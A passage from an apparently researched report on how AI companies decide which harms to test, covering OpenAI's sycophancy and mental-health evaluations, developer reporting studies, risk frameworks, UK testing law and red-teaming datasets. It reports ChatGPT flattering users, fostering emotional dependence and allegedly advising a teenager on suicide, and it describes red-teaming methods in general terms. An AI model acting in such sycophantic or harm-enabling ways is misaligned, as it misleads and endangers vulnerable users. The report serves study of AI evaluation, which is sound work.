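The researchers also cannot separate the coverage from the events behind it. When the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, Facebook had reasons to change its rules apart from the headlines. The researchers tried to adjust for other influences, but two of the results were the opposite of what one would expect. The hazard of a rule change was lower when there had been more news about regulators taking action, and 32 percent lower when a competitor had recently changed its own rules. The main finding may well still hold,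 but the model is probably missing something that affects when platforms change their rules.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI's record in 2025 is a single case, but it links specific harms to specific tests. On April 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

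OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily attached to a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users trying to do harm, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

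According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, the company's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. The investigators did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Three months later, it published results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a training signal for GPT-5.

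The controversy over OpenAI's update probably did more to speed up sycophancy testing than to inspire it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests was under way before the update and accelerated afterward. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had developed one in 2022, three years before the controversy.

Anthropic was still measuring sycophancy in 2026. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted that May, the company reported sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Test writers can use figures like these to find subjects that never made headlines. Nothing links the study to a particular controversy, but sycophancy was a well-known problem by then, and OpenAI's troubles may have made the work seem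 more urgent.

OpenAI's immediate fix was as narrow as Uber's. The company restored a late-March version of GPT-4o, which had gains in mathematics, science and coding that it wanted to keep. That version was also too flattering. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly criticized as sycophantic.

### From a lawsuit to a baseline test

OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance, although employees had worried about it for years. In 2020, many users of Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tried the underlying model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers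 from using its tools for adult content, a rule that dealt with only one kind of product.

In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although distressed people may also turn to a chatbot more. After the study, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea made no progress for months. OpenAI returned to the idea after reports of how severely some users had been affected.

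OpenAI introduced break reminders on August 4, 2025, announcing them in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It also admitted there that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that this was the first suit of its kind against the company, though Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, had faced a similar one the previous fall. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had advised their son on methods of suicide. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) also quotes their allegation that the chatbot had presented itself as the only one who understood him and had displaced his relationships with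 family and friends.

OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said it had planned to write more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. It acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, and that its first safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. For example, ChatGPT might not recognize the danger if someone who had not slept for two nights claimed to be invincible and able to drive around the clock.

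OpenAI updated its default model on October 3, 2025. On October 27, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the baseline safety tests for all future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. GPT-5.1, released that November, was the first new model tested against the expanded set.

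### What the August scores show

OpenAI compared the October model with the version of GPT-5 it released on August 15. The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of responses that met the company's standards on tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per category. The third shows the drop in the failure rate. The last shows OpenAI's estimate of how much less often ChatGPT fell short of those standards in actual use.

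| Category | August model | October model | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The August scores suggest that a model handles a harm worse when the company hasn't been testing for it. The model did well in 77 percent of hard conversations in the category that OpenAI had tested for years, but in only 27 and 50 percent in the two new categories.

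But each row comes from a different set of conversations, with its own written standard for a good response. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it may not have picked equally hard ones for each category. The choice of test also affects the score. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, the same August model scored 87 and 81 percent on two other self-harm tests.

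The new tests were also likely to make the August model look bad, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling poorly. If two equally good models each failed in 20 percent of conversations, and their failures were unrelated, then on a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0 percent and the second 80 percent. Real models share many failures, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would still exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's older tests also consist of hard cases, but the company already had them when it released the August model, so it could have found and fixed some of the failures beforehand.

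The last two columns of the table allow a rough check. For suicide and self-harm, failures fell by about as much in actual use as on the test. For the new categories, they fell by less in actual use, as one would expect if the new tests overstate the improvement. The estimates from actual use are also uncertain, because these conversations are rare and hard to detect. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The model clearly improved in all three categories, but it is much less certain how much worse it had been in the untested ones.

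The addendum also has scores for eleven older tests, and none of these scores rose by more than 13 percentage points between August and October. Threatening harassment, the weakest of the older categories, went from 65 to 71 percent. Over the same period, the score on the new mental health test rose by 65 points and the score on the new emotional reliance test by 47. Some of this contrast comes from how OpenAI built the new tests, but it is consistent with OpenAI putting most of its training effort into the harms in the news.

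Meanwhile, scores rose in ten of the eleven older categories and fell by less than a point in the other, extremism. If the new work displaced anything, it was more likely tests that nobody had written yet, which wouldn't appear in a table of scores.

### Whether the lawsuit caused the new tests

The Raines sued in August and the new baseline tests came in October, but OpenAI had begun much of the work before the lawsuit. In the August 4 announcement, OpenAI wrote that more than 90 physicians had helped it build scoring guides for complex conversations. In the GPT-5 system card, published 19 days before the lawsuit, it wrote that clinicians were giving feedback on its evaluations for emotional dependency and mental distress, and that it expected to share more soon. These statements are better evidence of earlier work than OpenAI's remark on the day of the lawsuit that it had been planning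 to share more anyway, because they predate the lawsuit.

Work that started before the lawsuit may still have started after the bad press. In *Delusional Thinking*, Landymore writes that the August 4 announcement followed more than a month of mounting reports of "AI psychosis", during which OpenAI kept giving the same prepared response. The company had also received private warnings in March, when Altman and other executives got a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

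The lawsuit clearly affected when OpenAI spoke publicly, as the company more or less admitted on August 26. It may also have influenced the decision to make the new tests permanent, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this or rules it out. The wider controversy and what employees were learning for themselves are more likely than the lawsuit to have made the subject a higher priority for the company.

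The best evidence that publicity mattered is that OpenAI shelved the break reminders until reports of severe harm appeared. But the reports also provided information, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to that or to the embarrassment. The *New York Times* eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. An employee who had doubted a month-long study could reasonably have changed their mind after reading about such cases. Walgrave and colleagues faced the same difficulty when studying Congress.

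A lawsuit against a competitor seems to have had less effect on OpenAI. Character.AI was already being sued in the fall of 2024, but in May 2025 OpenAI's release process still had no test for emotional reliance. This agrees with Ananny and Gillespie's observation that outcries tend to stay focused on one company. It is also some evidence against the idea that AI companies will end up with similar lists of harms because their staff follow the same news.

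### After the news moves on

Downs expected the programs created during a burst of public concern to outlive it. OpenAI's new mental health tests have lasted so far. They appear in its safety reports for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in the April scores. By August 2026, the company had made the tests more demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user replies to the model over a long conversation, so that problems have time to develop.

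These tests can't yet show what happens once public attention fades, because it hasn't faded. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled.

Sycophancy is a better test of what happens after a news peak, since the uproar over the GPT-4o update was mostly over by the summer of 2025. The GPT-5 system card had a section on sycophancy that August, but the shorter reports of October and November 2025 and the much longer one for GPT-5.6 a year later did not. OpenAI may have kept testing for it and only stopped publishing the results. It may also have covered part of the problem in its mental health tests, which a model that agrees with a user's delusions should fail. Two older categories, personal data and threatening harassment, also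 no longer had their own rows in the main table for GPT-5.6, though OpenAI may have merged or moved those tests.

A company can also keep a test but give it less weight. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that GPT-5.1's everyday version did slightly worse than the October model on both new categories, but OpenAI released it. In August 2026, the larger GPT-5.6 model scored 90 percent on the simulated self-harm conversations, down from 97 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released that model too, explaining that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. This decision may have been reasonable, since the tests are deliberately extreme, but it shows that including a harm in the baseline doesn't guarantee that a worse score will delay a release.

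Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI replaced its older set of tests for disallowed content because new models passed nearly all of them. The simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance may soon have the same problem, since every model in the GPT-5.6 report scored at least 96 percent. The scores are high partly because OpenAI measures the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy, so a conversation with one dangerous reply out of twenty still scores 95 percent. Determining whether a company's effort has declined since a news peak would require knowing when it last added hard cases to a test, which safety reports seldom disclose.

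Attention to one harm sometimes leads companies to address a related one. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its first set of tests for users under 18, and one of the six categories was eating disorders, six years after Krueger had found the problem. It was the weakest category for the outgoing model, at 64 percent, and still the weakest for GPT-5.6, at 81 percent. That September, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its next model had made some of its largest gains in this category. It also described tests of self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, as would be the case with a harmful series of meal plans. The published eating disorder tests cover only minors, however, so they would not show how the model treats an adult whose meal plans keep getting smaller.

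## What companies test when no scandal presses them

AI companies run many tests that no scandal prompted. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for handling catastrophic risks. It tracked four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that even OpenAI's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. OpenAI had therefore spent sixteen months testing for severe harms that, by its own account, its models couldn't yet cause. News coverage of people's fears may have influenced its decision to run these tests, but it can't have been responding to coverage of an actual disaster.

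### Other explanations and what they predict

At least six things besides public attention could decide which harms a company tests for. The last column of the table describes where each would lead to a different result than public attention would.

| Explanation | Harms most likely to get tests | Where it disagrees with public attention |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Those that a law or official code names | A harm named in law gets tests even if the press ignores it, and keeps them when the press loses interest |
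| Liability | Those with an identifiable victim and a traceable cause | A much-reported harm gets few tests if it is spread so thinly that nobody can easily sue |
| New capabilities | Those that a model has just become able to cause | Tests come before the first incident |
| Testability | Those that fit into one prompt and one response that a judge can mark | A famous harm goes untested if nobody can write a clear test for it |
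| Cost | Those with cheap or ready-made tests | Small developers test less than large ones, although they read the same news |
| Interests of staff and funders | Those that worry the people who do the work or pay for it | Tests stay the same when the news changes, and change when the staff does |

These explanations overlap, and public attention may act through some of them. If a scandal leads to a law that requires a test, regulation is the immediate cause of the test, but the scandal came first. New capabilities attract both reporters and test writers. Timing can help separate the explanations. Tests inspired by news should follow a burst of coverage, tests required by law should appear near the date the legal duty takes effect, and tests for a new capability should appear with the first model that has it.

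Liability can encourage or discourage testing, so its effect is hard to predict. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to find a dangerous failure before a customer does. But a record of the failure could later help convince a court that the company knew about it, which is a reason not to look, or at least not to publish.

Testability is different from cost. Money can pay for a longer study or more annotators, but it doesn't help much when nobody can say what a good response would be. Job loss belongs to the domain with the most coverage in the six-country news study, yet no single prompt and response can show that a model has put someone out of work. Companies would have many tests for job loss if they chose tests by public attention, but almost none if they chose them by testability.

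### What developers report about their models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on routine testing. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model. About five in six came from companies, and the rest came from universities, nonprofits and government bodies. It also covers 248 sources that appeared after release, including peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, which rank models by test score. Outsiders alone produced 211 of these.

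The researchers scored the reports from 0 to 3 in seven categories of social impact. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation and 1 for a vague mention, such as a remark that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers looked for information such as hardware and energy use instead of test scores. In September 2025, they also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models.

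Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party reports scored 2.64. Third-party reports scored higher in all seven categories, but the averages exaggerate the gap. A developer's report got a zero for every category it left out, whereas the researchers found third-party reports by searching for evaluations in a given category, so a study of bias didn't get a zero for ignoring carbon emissions. The 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers published later, because the 186 release reports alone average about 0.56.

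The next table gives yearly averages for those release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures. The averages cover only 17 reports for 2022, compared with 38 for 2023, 74 for 2024 and 47 for the first three quarters of 2025.

| Category | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
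| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of annotators and moderators | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Sensitive content has scored highest since 2023, although its average in those years was still below the score for a vague mention. Working conditions scored lowest, and only 8 percent of release reports mentioned them. Outsiders could hardly supply the missing information, since they can't see whom a developer employs or what it pays them.

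Limited resources don't explain the differences between developers very well. Some interviewees complained about a shortage of researchers and the time it takes to design a new evaluation. But Cohere, a much smaller company than OpenAI, averaged 1.0, compared with OpenAI's 0.74, and the well-funded xAI scored zero in every category for all three of its models in the sample.

### Why sensitive content comes first

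The interviewees gave several reasons for the attention to sensitive content. One, who worked for a company, said that developers had "more knowledge and visibility" around it, while other categories were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". The first of these reasons is close to salience, and the second is testability. Another interviewee said that businesses worry about their reputations and concentrate on toxic language because it is already part of "the corporate risk management model", which is less true of bias or unequal performance. A third said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

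Third-party evaluations help to separate these reasons. Reuel and colleagues counted 101 third-party evaluations of sensitive content in Anthropic's models but only 29 of bias. For Google's models, the figures were 127 and 27. University researchers have no reason to protect Google from embarrassment, so concern for corporate reputation can't explain why they also test sensitive content more often. They may do so because it is easier to test. A judge can usually recognize a slur in a single response, while bias may appear only when someone compares hundreds of responses about different groups. Outsiders might also be following the news or using tests that companies made popular. The counts also give a lot of weight to leaderboards, which can apply one test to dozens of models.

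Outsiders' choice of models looks more like an effect of attention. They mostly evaluated models from the United States, followed by China, and Reuel and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the models' popularity. A little-known model can therefore have the same failure as a famous one for much longer before anyone publicly reports it.

### When attention leads to silence

Reuel and colleagues point out that difficulty can't explain the decline in environmental reporting, because developers had managed it before. Part of the decline probably comes from a change in who was publishing. University developers averaged 1.50 in this category and companies 0.59, so a few university models could have raised the average for the small 2022 sample. But the study also found that individual developers disclosed less over time. Meta, for example, reported its bias evaluations in detail for its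 early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said bias got reasonable consideration but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay".

The simplest form of agenda-setting predicts that a subject will get more work when it becomes a political fight, but these two people described the opposite. Publicity probably leads companies to add tests when nearly everybody agrees that something is harmful, as with child abuse, but it may make them go quiet when people disagree about what the harm is. Bias may be such a subject because, in the American news coverage described earlier, outlets on the left and right both reported on biased AI but meant different failures. The same test score may therefore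 reassure one side and anger the other.

The timing supports the political explanation only loosely. Bias scores dropped sharply in the third quarter of 2024, before the US election that November. The 11 reports from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.09, higher than the average for any full year in the table. With so few reports in a quarter, a handful of thorough developers can change the average.

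A bigger limitation is that the study measured what companies reported, and a company can run a test without publishing the result, as OpenAI may have done with sycophancy. A company that "downplays" bias might write fewer test prompts, or it might run the same prompts and leave the scores out of its report. Reporting on environmental costs is even weaker evidence about safety data, because no prompt can reveal how much electricity a model's training used. The study also left out dangers such as biological weapons, so a developer with a low average may have done a lot of other safety testing. Ten interviews can show that these motives exist in some companies, but not how common they are.

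### What company researchers publish

Research papers also indicate what companies study when they have some freedom to choose. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities.

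The companies increasingly researched alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing, both of which happen before a model's release. Their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and copyright.

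Public attention explains only some of this list. Misinformation got a good deal of news coverage, so if coverage drove research, there should be no shortage of research on it. The shortage of research on addictive features is easier to explain this way, because people's dependence on chatbots got little coverage before late 2024, and the papers stop a month before OpenAI's overly flattering update. With copyright, liability may matter more, since a company defending itself against publishers has little to gain from a paper on how much of their text its model can reproduce.

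Much of the preference for work before release may exist because that work is easier to do. A company can put questions to an unreleased model in an afternoon, but it has to follow real users for months to learn whether a model's diet advice is making them ill. Outside researchers usually can't follow users because they have no access to the conversations, and Strauss and colleagues recommend giving them more access. However, a count of papers leaves out what companies investigate privately. OpenAI, for instance, was running trials of new models on real users in early 2025 and did not write up every one as research.

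### The risks that company frameworks track

Companies have written down their reasons for choosing some of the most serious risks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved its closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
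- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the harm wasn't possible in that form, or at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

The list of criteria includes testability but not news coverage. The last criterion excludes most harms that build up gradually and could still be reversed. The harmful meal plans would fail it, and probably the severity criterion too. OpenAI notes that other parts of its safety work address less severe harms, as its mental health tests do.

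Only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Self-improvement means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model more capable. Existential risk had received little news coverage by late 2024, so self-improvement is probably in the top three more because of expected capabilities and OpenAI staff's concerns than because of the general press.

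In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks that its framework identified and evaluated, but the company removed it in April. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to study persuasion, forbid the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. The practical difference is timing, because OpenAI measures a tracked risk before each major release but investigates misuse after people have the model.

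According to Fortune (2025), the new framework divided AI safety and security experts. Some praised its clearer categories and emphasis on emerging threats, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the removal of persuasion outright. It also argued that a company can't stay safe by defending only against threats it can describe in detail. This objection applies to the first two criteria in general, because the harms a company understands least are the hardest to describe and measure.

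The removal fits poorly with the idea that companies follow the news, because political deception and manipulation had received far more coverage than existential risk. Interest in election manipulation may have faded after the US vote in November 2024, but OpenAI gave severity as its reason, and there is no direct evidence that it was responding to news coverage.

OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories. The company explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. Secrecy laws made a very severe harm harder to test, and OpenAI moved it to a "research category" for risks that need more work before the company can track them. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse to help build weapons.

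The European Union's Code of Practice has a different list of risks. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the chapter as a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act, and they give OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that evaluating a model is integral to its whole life cycle. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess. The table compares these with both versions of OpenAI's framework.

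| Risk | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Always assessed |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Always assessed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Always assessed |
| Autonomy and loss of human control | Tracked as model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities in research categories | Always assessed |
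| Persuasion and manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Always assessed |

Manipulation is therefore a useful case for comparing the influence of regulation with that of public attention. If regulation has a strong influence, companies that sign the code should test for manipulation whether or not it is in the news. If they test only after a scandal, the code has less influence than it appears to.

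None of the three lists includes job losses, energy use or discrimination, although the first two belong to the domain that dominated the pooled news coverage. The EU code does require companies to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but leaves them more choice about which ones. The lists resemble one another partly because their writers read each other's work. OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria and that it adopted a reporting practice similar to Anthropic's. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that companies are responding to the same headlines.

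### When the law forbids the test

British law makes it hard to test whether a model will generate images of child sexual abuse. A red teamer confirms a failure by getting the model to produce the harmful material, but producing or possessing these images is a crime, so an attempt would be legal only if the model refused. Without this obstacle, almost every explanation of what companies test would lead us to expect thorough testing, because the images are illegal and widely condemned and the harm is severe.

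AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that neither developers nor child protection organizations could test models directly and that most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". For instance, a developer might check that an image model refuses to make sexual pictures of adults and hope that it would also refuse to make them of children. This law limits how many tests a company can run, and someone counting those tests could easily mistake a low number for a lack of concern.

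Meanwhile, the harm was growing quickly. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives this as an increase of 26,385 percent, which implies only 13 videos the year before. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, but analysts found and assessed these videos, so the count depends less on journalists than most counts of AI incidents do.

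In November 2025, the British government proposed amendments to a bill to make testing legal. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk. The bill already allowed ministers to authorize some testing for child abuse images. The amendments extended this to advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners argued more was needed.

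The bill became law on April 29, 2026, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but that did not make testing legal. The relevant section took effect on June 29 and lets a minister create a legal defense for authorized testers through regulations, which can include conditions, fees and fines. A company can rely on the defense only once the regulations are in place and it has an authorization. AISI expected only a few organizations to get one.

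The section also allows testing without requiring it. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified wider gaps in British law, including the definition of harms and acceptable risks, official access to models, safety evidence before release, and liability. For many AI harms, a company in Britain can therefore still largely decide for itself what to test.

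## How red teamers and annotators decide which harms are recorded

A company that is free to choose its own tests often leaves part of that choice to the people it hires to run them. Red teamers choose what to attack, and annotators decide whether the model's response was harmful. Harms that no red teamer thinks of are missing from the data. When annotators miss a harm, they label the response acceptable, and training on that label could make the model more likely to respond the same way.

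### What red teamers attack when they can choose

Anthropic ran one of the largest early red-teaming projects and published the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to misbehave. Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. Anthropic told them to make the chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave them a few example topics, but otherwise let them choose what to attack. It deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the same workers also decided what counted as harm when they picked the more harmful of two possible responses after each message. Anthropic used these choices to train its models.

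Reviewers later tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by type. The most common types were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical but nonviolent behavior (such as lying), and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tried to exploit the model's ability to write code, such as a request for a program that would knock a website offline, although its training data included code.

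News coverage doesn't explain this pattern well. Terrorism and child abuse are often in the news, yet relatively few workers chose them. The instructions may matter more, since workers asked to elicit "offensive" things will naturally start with insults and slurs. Anthropic also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which was a sensible way to protect them but probably kept them away from some of the worst harms. Pay may have mattered too, because workers earned more per hour if they worked faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a particular letter, which yields a new attack every few seconds. Nobody asked the workers why they picked their topics, so these explanations are guesses.

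About 50 of the 324 workers wrote around 80 percent of the attacks, so the harms those 50 had in mind shaped most of the data. If one person in a hundred would think of a particular harm, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 324 workers would think of it (1 − 0.99³²⁴), but only about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the 50 busiest would. The workers also weren't very diverse. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 82 percent were white, one was Hispanic, two were 65 or older and none was under 25.

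### What changes when the company assigns the topics

Google DeepMind tried giving red teamers much more specific instructions. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used software to generate a separate assignment for each conversation. Each assignment specified a rule to get the model to break, how hard to push, and a use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also specified a race, a gender or a combination of the two to target. Red teamers still chose the topic but had to commit to it before they started. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

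Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these with Anthropic's data, with conversations from a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and with real conversations in which users had flagged something undesirable. Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters by similarity, and the researchers named the clusters by theme. The table shows the percentage of each source's conversations that fell under some of these themes, calculated from the published counts.

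| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21 | 1 | 1 | under 1 |
| Crime and malicious use | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3 | 25 | under 1 | 3 |
| Gender and race bias | 4 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| Racism | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Medicine and wellness | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Advice and recommendations | 1 | under 1 | 1 | 30 |
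| Image analysis and software | under 1 | under 1 | 0 | 13 |

Red teamers in all three projects concentrated on certain subjects. Although they had a lot of freedom, Anthropic's workers concentrated on crime and the DEF CON participants on personal data. The organizers had not described these subjects as their main targets. STAR's red teamers concentrated on bias and medicine because their assignments covered those topics. Assigning topics therefore let DeepMind control what the attacks covered, but it did not make them broader. It also makes the company's list of rules more important, because if no rule covers eating disorders, no assignment will mention them, and they will come up only if someone happens to choose them.

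The last column differs greatly from the other three. Almost a third of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, which red teamers nearly ignored. Users may flag an answer for being useless, so this doesn't mean that a third of harm comes from bad advice. Red teamers in the STAR project couldn't upload files, which partly explains the gap for images and software. Still, red teamers seem to spend most of their time imitating people with bad intentions or testing for prejudice, and very little imitating someone who just wants advice, which is the kind of conversation where the harmful meal plans would come up.

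### Who writes the instructions

Since STAR, much red teaming has become automated, with one language model attacking another. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. A person still has to tell the attacking model what to look for. To test how much these instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, to name different harms at different levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself.

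Changing the type of harm (physical, psychological or to a person's autonomy) typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24. Changing the target model changed them by a factor of 1.31. More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but 5 percent of the time when they named a specific harm, such as instructions for making the poison ricin. GLM-5.2 probably recognized the most notorious requests and refused them. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models.

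Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of harms an exercise covers is largely a design decision. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks worked, not which harms the attacker overlooked. It does show that a low number of failures in a category may come from badly chosen instructions as well as from a safe model. When a language model generates the attacks, news coverage can still influence their topics through the person who writes the model's instructions. That person's choice affects thousands of attacks, whereas a crowdworker's choice of topic usually affected a single conversation.

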